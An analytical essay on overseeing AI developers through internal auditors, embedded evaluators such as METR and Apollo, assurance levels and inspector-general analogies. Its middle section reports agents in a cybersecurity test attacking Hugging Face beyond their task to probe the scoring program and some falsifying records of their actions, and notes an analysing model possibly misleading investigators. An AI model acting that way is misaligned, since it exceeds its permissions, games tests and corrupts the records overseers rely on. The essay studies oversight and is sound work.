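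They favour a permanent head of audit inside the company who brings in outside specialists for particular jobs. Outsourcing the whole function spreads sensitive information further and relies on people who know the company less well, although it looks more independent.

High-risk areas normally get an audit once a year. That is too slow for AI models, so Gomez and colleagues suggest adding urgent reviews, which take six to eight weeks, and some automated monitoring. More frequent audits take safety staff away from their own work to answer the auditors' questions.

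Auditors should draw only the conclusions that their access supports. Policies and organisation charts show only what the company intends. Interviews and incident records show whether staff act as intended, and auditors need technical material such as logs to check the models themselves. If the company withholds any of this evidence, the auditors should narrow their conclusions accordingly.

Both proposals acknowledge that internal auditors slow a company down and that management can gain influence over them. Schuett adds that few people understand both auditing and AI. He also found no sign that any leading developer had an internal audit function, so the case for having one relies on experience in other industries.

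### Evaluators with desks inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow AI progress and made embedded evaluators the first step of his plan. Sam Altman quickly pledged that OpenAI would have them too.

Anthropic announced its main arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees now have desks at Anthropic, company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Clubic's French report *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. The evaluators cannot see customer data or privileged discussions with lawyers, and they do not normally see the models' design, because METR may work for other AI companies.

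METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto publication. The company can demand redactions only in narrow categories that it set in advance. If METR thinks the redactions are excessive, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted material.

An Arabic news report, Elbadil's *أنثروبيك تمنح باحثي METR صلاحيات موظفين لتقييم نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*, describes three tiers of evaluators at Anthropic, with METR alone at the top. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without permission. Those in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

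Anthropic says evaluators should own no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture, the consulting firm Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, hardly meets these criteria. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work and that the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

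OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation gets access to the material it needs for its assessment, which can include unreleased models, source code and training data. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers and whether the company would notice.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from interviews with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

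In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of partners but argues that these terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. He appears to be right, since an employee who finds an unexpected problem can keep asking about it, whereas an evaluator with access for one assessment may have to request more access.

Evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, the dismissals could make its staff more cautious with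 the evaluators it has since invited.

### What an outside auditor can conclude

A three-week audit cannot justify the same confidence as a three-year audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance to make the difference clear.

| Level | What the auditor does | What the auditor might conclude | What could escape notice | Rough cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
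| 1. Limited | Tests one system for a few weeks and largely trusts the company's statements | Standard tests found no sign of a particular danger | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Spends months repeating some of the company's tests, reading decision records and interviewing staff | The company tested the model as it said, and followed its rules for release | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
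| 3. High | Monitors the company for years, with authority to examine anything | The company has not hidden any major training run | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Checks continuously, down to the computer hardware | The company kept to agreed limits, even if it was trying to cheat | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

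In January 2026 the best existing assessments reached only the first level. Brundage and colleagues recommend that level as a minimum for advanced AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought the top two were not yet feasible. (Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo, and would benefit from more demand for audits.)

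They do not consider internal audit independent enough to provide credible assurance on its own. They also want rules that bar lead auditors of outside firms from owning shares in the company and keep those firms from relying heavily on one client. If a company withholds information without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, which would reduce the advantage of withholding it.

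The companies' current promises are much vaguer. On 29 September 2026, executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed a voluntary White House accord. It includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Either a short test of one model or a long investigation of a whole company could arguably satisfy that wording. Funding, access and reporting also remain open questions.

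Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. A legal duty makes it harder for a company to drop an audit when money or time is short. It protects the auditor's independence less if the company can switch to a more accommodating firm the following year.

### Compared with a statutory IG

| | Who chooses the auditor? | Who pays? | Who can end the arrangement? | Who receives bad news? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
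| Internal audit function | The company, ideally through its board | The company | The board | The board |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Probably METR, which does not normally take payment for such work | Presumably Anthropic, since it is voluntary | Anthropic and, after redactions, the public |
| Outside auditor under the accord | The company | Usually the company | The company, at least by not renewing the contract | The company, and others if the contract allows |
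| Statutory IG of a large department | The President, with the Senate's consent | Congress | The President, after notifying Congress | The department's head, Congress and usually the public |

A company's auditor is in a weaker position than a statutory IG in most respects. The company invites the auditor in and can usually withdraw the invitation, while a cabinet secretary cannot choose or dismiss the IG. Internal auditors come closest to an IG's routine access, but only the board sees their findings unless the directors release them.

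METR's evaluators would keep their jobs if a developer dismissed them, which gives METR an advantage over an IG. The IGs dismissed in January 2025 lost their offices and staff the same day. If Anthropic ended its arrangement with METR, the evaluators would lose their access, but outsiders would notice that they had gone. However, an IG's deputy takes over automatically, while no one would be required to replace METR.

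### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face's systems while taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then let outsiders investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the work of two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the research organisation Redwood.

They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, mostly about which models took part, what the agents did and why. OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000, but no fee. They planned to spend two days at the company and ended up spending six, because their first drafts exposed gaps in the evidence:

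1. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which record what an agent did and its written reasoning. OpenAI had picked these by searching for signs of the break-in.
2. The investigators asked how OpenAI had chosen the transcripts, and later pointed out that the set was incomplete. OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually provided nearly 1,200 transcripts from a broader search. Some of these were already in the first set.
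3. To check the new set, they took 100 random messages that agents had sent each other and looked for the transcript behind each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity.

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 joined the attack, despite recognising that it was outside their task. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at learning how the test's scoring program worked, rather than at stealing the answers. Some agents also experimented with falsifying the records of their actions, but the investigators found only small-scale cases.

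OpenAI published its own 37-page report on the same day as the investigators' 91-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had drawn partly on the investigators' work, so it is hard to tell how much they added to the company's account. They did not see the company's report in advance, and checking its claims was outside their remit. Their clearest contribution was to test whether the evidence was complete and to publish what they could not establish.

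METR had already set out what a thorough investigation of this kind would need, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR got only part of this at OpenAI.

| What METR wanted | What it got |
| --- | --- |
| The ability to run every model involved | No access to the model behind about 95% of the agents, which OpenAI had shut down |
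| Complete records | About 1,300 transcripts in all, most with small parts missing |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, because the causes in training were outside the agreed questions |

Most transcripts were too long for the three investigators to read, so they used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to analyse them. Other copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. The investigators found that the copy they used made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

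OpenAI also limited the examination to the period from 26 June to 13 July. That left out the use of unauthorised message boards during training since May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The agreement also excluded the company's safeguards, internal investigation and plans to fix the problem.

None of the seven questions covered whether managers had made poor decisions. As in the Abu Ghraib inquiries, the terms of the investigation limited whom the investigators could blame. They could explain what the agents had done but had no mandate to ask who had approved the test or whether anyone had ignored a warning.

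OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators were allowed to state whether OpenAI had removed anything important without acknowledgement, and they wrote that it had not. This gives readers some protection, but they still have to trust the investigators' judgement of what was important.

METR called the exercise an excellent precedent. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* criticised OpenAI's restrictive terms and wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents. Both views are reasonable, because OpenAI shared far more than companies usually do after such an incident but still controlled the questions.

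### Late, poorly informed, leaky and dependent?

Supporters of in-house safety teams can point out that outside auditors often arrive too late. The investigators reached OpenAI 16 days after the last significant attack on Hugging Face, so they could not have interrupted the incident, though their findings may help prevent another. Embedded evaluators partly solve this problem because they can examine a model during training, but they can only warn the company, and its leaders still decide whether to stop.

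Outsiders also know less than employees. The team at OpenAI misunderstood a recurring term in the agents' messages until its third visit, a mistake an employee might have corrected on the first day. Access to colleagues and internal tools should narrow this gap at Anthropic, but six evaluators may struggle to keep up with so much material. Jacob Krell, who works for a security firm, says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that Anthropic's comparison with resident bank examiners works against the company, because large banks have teams of examiners and decades of experience with them.

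The companies' own staff share some of this ignorance. AI companies told NPR that evaluation science is far from good enough to ensure that models always behave as people intend. An outside team may also think of a test that the company's staff have overlooked, so it is useful even if it knows less than they do.

Leaks are a real risk because stolen models or training methods could help criminals as well as competitors. Brundage and colleagues suggest having auditors work on site or on monitored devices, with penalties for mishandling secrets. Anthropic also keeps its embedded team's work from METR employees who collaborate with the company on other projects. These precautions seem sufficient for most documents and interviews. A company may reasonably refuse access to the most sensitive technical details, but the auditor should then say what remains unchecked.

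The hardest objection is that an auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. Other industries have repeatedly had trouble when companies choose their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues want someone other than the audited company to pay at the third level of assurance, and they called for progress on such arrangements by the end of 2026. One way to do this would be to charge every developer a fee and have an independent body assign the auditors.

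METR avoids most of this problem by refusing fees, but it still needs companies to let it in. In its report on the Hugging Face attack, the investigators wrote that they worried about discouraging AI developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but they had a reason to soften their words, as an adviser who depends on a leader's trust does. They also lacked a statutory IG's legal right to the files.

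## Using both: which problems go to the adviser and which to the auditor

The professional rules for government auditors mostly forbid a team from advising on work and then certifying it. Under such rules, a company's own safety team generally could not advise leaders while a model is in training and then certify to the board, or the public, that the finished model is safe. Using the safety team for both would be convenient because it already has the access that outside auditors must ask for.

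### Can one team do both jobs?

Auditors of American government programmes use GAO's *Government Auditing Standards*. The current edition (2024) applies to performance audits that begin on or after 15 December 2025. The major changes GAO lists concern quality management, so the rules on independence seem to have carried over from the previous edition.

GAO's *Independence*, the chapter that sets out those rules, lists the "self-review threat" as one of seven dangers. Auditors who have done other work for an organisation may fail to judge that work properly, for example when they report on how well a management system they designed performs. This can happen even to honest auditors, because someone who overlooked a weakness when designing a safeguard can easily overlook it again when checking it.

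Auditors can sometimes fix the problem by keeping the people who did the earlier work off the audit, or by having another audit organisation evaluate that work. But GAO considers some jobs to be management's responsibility, and an auditor who does one of them loses independence, whatever precautions follow. These jobs include designing internal controls, monitoring them continuously, and supplying the main basis for management's important decisions on the matter under audit.

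Suppose a safety team trains a model to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks and then reports on whether it refuses. Because the team wrote the training examples, it will tend to write similar test questions. The model may then pass the test and still help someone who phrases a request in an unfamiliar way. Under GAO's rules, the team has designed a control, and its test results are probably the main basis for the leaders' decision on release. It therefore cannot independently audit either the safeguard or the decision.

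The team should still test its own work, because it cannot otherwise tell whether the training is succeeding. It also knows better than anyone where the model is likely to fail. An auditor can use the team's tests and knowledge, but has to add its own tests before vouching for the result.

Splitting the safety team in two, with one half building the safeguard and the other checking it, would help, but not enough to satisfy GAO, which treats all the units of an audit organisation as one when it judges independence. If both halves had the same head of safety, they would still report to someone whose reputation depended on the safeguard.

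An exception for performance audits lets auditors do otherwise forbidden work if it is unrelated to the subject of the audit. A safety team might therefore be able to audit the company's handling of employee complaints. The exception is less useful for auditing models, because developers reuse the same methods and safeguards from one model to the next.

None of this binds an AI company, and a small developer may have only a few people who can run the tests. When a law forces government auditors into a conflict they cannot avoid, GAO tells them to disclose it. Such a developer could at least do the same by stating in its release report that the people who built a safeguard also tested it.

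### How the Pentagon divides the work

The service IGs handle most complaints. GAO counted 3,651 open cases across the four services, mostly using figures from the end of 2021. DoD OIG reported that from April to September 2025 it completed 16 investigations of senior officials, reprisals and attempts to stop service members from contacting Congress or an IG. The two figures measure different things in different years, but the auditor clearly investigates only a small share of complaints itself.

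The Pentagon gives the DoD IG special powers over two kinds of case. One is reprisal against a service member who reported wrongdoing. Under the U.S. Code's *Protected communications; prohibition of retaliatory personnel actions*, such a complaint to a service IG goes through these steps:

1. The service IG promptly notifies the DoD IG.
2. The service IG decides whether there is enough evidence to investigate. If not, the matter goes to the DoD IG for review.
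3. If an investigation goes ahead, the investigating IG must be outside the immediate chain of command of both the complainant and the accused, or at least one level above the complainant's organisation.
4. The DoD IG determines or approves the result, whoever investigated.

The DoD IG also has what GAO calls the "first right of refusal", meaning it can take any of these cases for itself.

The law also requires an IG to investigate the wrongdoing that the service member originally reported, if nobody has done so or if the first inquiry was biased or inadequate. Otherwise the IG could determine whether a commander had retaliated and leave the original problem alone. If reprisal is proven, the secretary of the service still decides on discipline or other correction, but must do so within 30 days and explain any refusal to the Secretary of Defense.

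Allegations against senior officials are the other special category. The Department of Defense's *Investigations of Allegations Against Senior DoD Officials* (2013) requires the services to report them to the DoD IG within five workdays, and GAO found the same deadline in the 2020 version. The directive covers current and former generals, admirals, senior civilians and presidential appointees. A service may not begin investigating until it has reported the allegation and coordinated with the DoD IG. If the DoD IG takes the case and thinks telling the service would harm the investigation, it can tell only the Secretary of Defense.

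The DoD IG can also help an ordinary complaint avoid the Army's new credibility test. *Army IG Overhaul Restores Command Authority* (2026), an article from the small news site STL.News, reports that a March 2026 Army directive exempts complaints that the DoD IG's hotline refers for action. Under the directive, an Army IG also cannot direct what a command does with a complaint after referring it there.

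The Pentagon sends cases upward according to who may have done wrong and whether someone has retaliated, rather than how much harm the problem could cause. That suits an organisation worried about misconduct, but an AI developer should also worry about honest bad judgement, such as a chief executive who believes a dangerous model is safe. The developer's rule for sending cases to the auditor should therefore cover any finding that a leader overruled or ignored a safety warning, even if nobody alleges misconduct.

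### Three lines inside a company

Large companies often organise risk management in "three lines". The people who make and sell the product form the first line and are responsible for its risks. Specialists such as the safety team form the second, and internal auditors form the third.

| Line | At an AI developer | Nearest equivalent at the Pentagon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | Engineers and product managers | Commanders and their units |
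| Second | Safety team | Command IGs |
| Third | Internal audit function | DoD IG |

The match is loose. The DoD IG reports to Congress, while internal auditors usually report to nobody beyond the board. Safety teams also do first-line work when they train a model to refuse dangerous requests. A team with duties in the first two lines cannot credibly serve as the third.

The three lines divide people by the kind of work they do, while the Pentagon's special rules divide cases by whom they concern. An internal auditor can examine a sample of the safety team's tests without waiting for a complaint, and might find that the tests are poor even though everyone is happy with them. But an auditor following an annual plan may miss an executive who punishes a researcher next week. A developer therefore needs both regular checks of ordinary work and a rule that sends certain cases to the auditor immediately.

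| Problem | Who should handle it | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A weakness in a model during training | Safety team | It can get the model fixed quickly |
| Whether the safety team's own safeguard is good enough for release | Auditor | The team would be judging its own work |
| A leader hid, ignored or overruled a warning | Auditor | The leader should not control the inquiry |
| Someone retaliated against an employee who raised a concern | Auditor | The employee needs someone outside the reporting line |
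| The safety team closed a concern without action | Safety team, with the auditor checking a sample | A full second review of every case would cost too much |

### An example with invented numbers

A second office may make leaders more guarded with the first. Some arithmetic helps show what determines whether it is still worth having. All the numbers are invented, including the 30% of safety problems assumed to implicate the company's leaders.

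| | Adviser | Auditor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of problems it hears about | 80% | 50% |
| Share of those that get corrected, if leaders are not implicated | 70% | 60% |
| Share of those that get corrected, if leaders are implicated | 20% | 60% |

Suppose the company has 1,000 problems, of which 700 are ordinary and 300 implicate leaders. An adviser alone hears of 560 ordinary problems and gets 392 corrected. It also hears of 240 that implicate leaders but gets only 48 corrected, for a total of 440. An auditor alone gets 210 ordinary problems and 90 that implicate leaders corrected, for a total of 300.

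If ordinary problems go to the adviser and leadership problems go to the auditor, the company corrects more than it would with either office alone:

| Arrangement | Ordinary problems corrected | Leadership problems corrected | Total | Share of all problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adviser alone | 392 | 48 | 440 | 44% |
| Auditor alone | 210 | 90 | 300 | 30% |
| Both, with correct routing | 392 | 90 | 482 | 48.2% |
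| Both, but the adviser hears only 70% | 343 | 90 | 433 | 43.3% |

The gain from having both is small and easily lost. It disappears if the auditor's presence makes people more cautious and the adviser hears of fewer than about 71% of problems, instead of 80%. At 70%, the company does slightly worse than with the adviser alone.

The choice also depends on how often the board acts on the auditor's findings. If the board acted on only 20% of the leadership problems the auditor reported, 30 would be corrected, compared with the adviser's 48. Under these assumptions, a company with a passive board would do better to leave those cases with the adviser.

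If a company has only one of the two offices, the adviser gets more problems corrected than the auditor until 65% of problems implicate leaders, when each gets 300 corrected. Few companies are likely to be that badly led. But this comparison counts all problems equally, which favours the adviser if the problems that implicate leaders are also the most dangerous. For example, one decision to release an unsafe model could do more harm than hundreds of skipped checks.

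The combined figure of 48.2% assumes that the auditor learns of leadership problems only through its own sources. If the adviser passed on the ones it heard about, the auditor would know of at least 240 instead of 150, and the total would rise to 536. Even if this reduced trust and the adviser heard of only 70% of all problems, the total would be 469, still higher than with the adviser alone. So a duty to refer these cases could be worth some loss of trust. The loss might be larger than this, though, because leaders would have a particular reason to hide their own mistakes from an adviser who had to report them.

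### A finding three weeks before release

Suppose an AI developer plans to release a model in three weeks. The safety team trained it to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks, and in the team's test it refused 99 of 100. A researcher discovers that many of the test requests were also in the training data. She tries 100 new ones, and the model refuses only 85. She also finds that an engineer warned the head of research about the overlap a month ago, and that the head of research replied that it could wait until after the launch.

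**With only an adviser**, the researcher tells the head of safety that afternoon, and the chief executive knows by the next morning. Engineers can begin retraining the model immediately. But the safety team also writes the new test, so it is checking its own work again, with a deadline approaching. Reporting the overlap is also more awkward for the head of safety, who has to work with the head of research every day and may be tempted to call it an accident. If the chief executive had agreed to leave the problem until after the launch, the report would probably go no further.

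**With only an auditor**, the overlap might not come to light in time, because the researcher found it in her daily work. An auditor who did find it would have good reason to ask who else had known, and could take the message to the board. Even the urgent reviews that Gomez and colleagues propose take six to eight weeks, so the auditor would have to warn the board on incomplete evidence, and the directors would have to be willing to postpone the launch in response.

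**With both**, the work could go like this:

1. The head of safety tells the chief executive about the test on the first day, and the engineers start retraining the model.
2. Within five working days, the safety team gives the auditor the message and the results of both tests. Company rules require this, so nobody has to decide whether to accuse a colleague.
3. The auditor, or an outside evaluator it hires, writes questions that the safety team has not seen and tries them on the retrained model. The board and the chief executive get the results before they decide on the release.
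4. The head of research takes no part in that decision. The auditor investigates what he knew, which may take months.

The company needs to know whether the model is safe before releasing it, but it can usually find out afterwards why the head of research ignored the warning. The release should wait for that investigation only if he might have suppressed other warnings about the same model.

The arrangement has drawbacks even when it works. The independent test could delay the launch by a week, and the head of research may say less to the safety team in future.

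### Who decides where a problem goes

If the chief executive chooses which cases the auditor sees, the ones that most need an auditor may never reach it. The Pentagon requires notice of every case in a category and lets the auditor choose which to take. But someone still has to decide whether a case belongs in the category. The directive on senior officials covers only credible allegations, so a service that disbelieves an allegation may conclude that it doesn't have to report it. The reprisal law is stronger because under it the DoD IG also receives the complaints that a service IG wants to drop.

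Both rules depend on the service IG's cooperation, and at Tailhook the Naval IG never made the required report about senior officials. Staff therefore need their own way to reach the auditor. The U.S. Code forbids anyone to stop a service member from lawfully contacting an IG, and a developer could promise its employees the same protection. It could also give the auditor a list of every concern the safety team has closed.

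The categories of problem that the safety team must report to the auditor should be narrow and written down in advance. If the team must report "anything serious", an executive cannot know which conversations will stay private. A short list lets leaders discuss an ordinary technical worry without expecting it to reach the board.

Two offices also cost more than one, and engineers may have to answer the same questions twice. The DoD IG limits this duplication by reviewing the services' finished investigations and asking for more detail when needed. An AI company's auditor could likewise review most of the safety team's tests and repeat only those that a release depends on. But a reviewer may miss gaps in the evidence the first team collected.

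The opposite danger is that neither office does the work. The safety team may assume the auditor will test a safeguard thoroughly, while the auditor assumes the safety team already has. The Department of Defense deals with this by requiring a military service to investigate an allegation against a senior official unless the DoD IG says it is taking the case. A developer could similarly make the safety team responsible for each problem until the auditor accepts it in writing.

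That default would work badly for a complaint about the chief executive, because an overworked auditor could leave it with people who report to the chief executive. The military can give a reprisal case to an IG at a higher headquarters, but a company has none. Its auditor should therefore have to take every complaint about the chief executive, and the board should give the auditor enough staff to do so.
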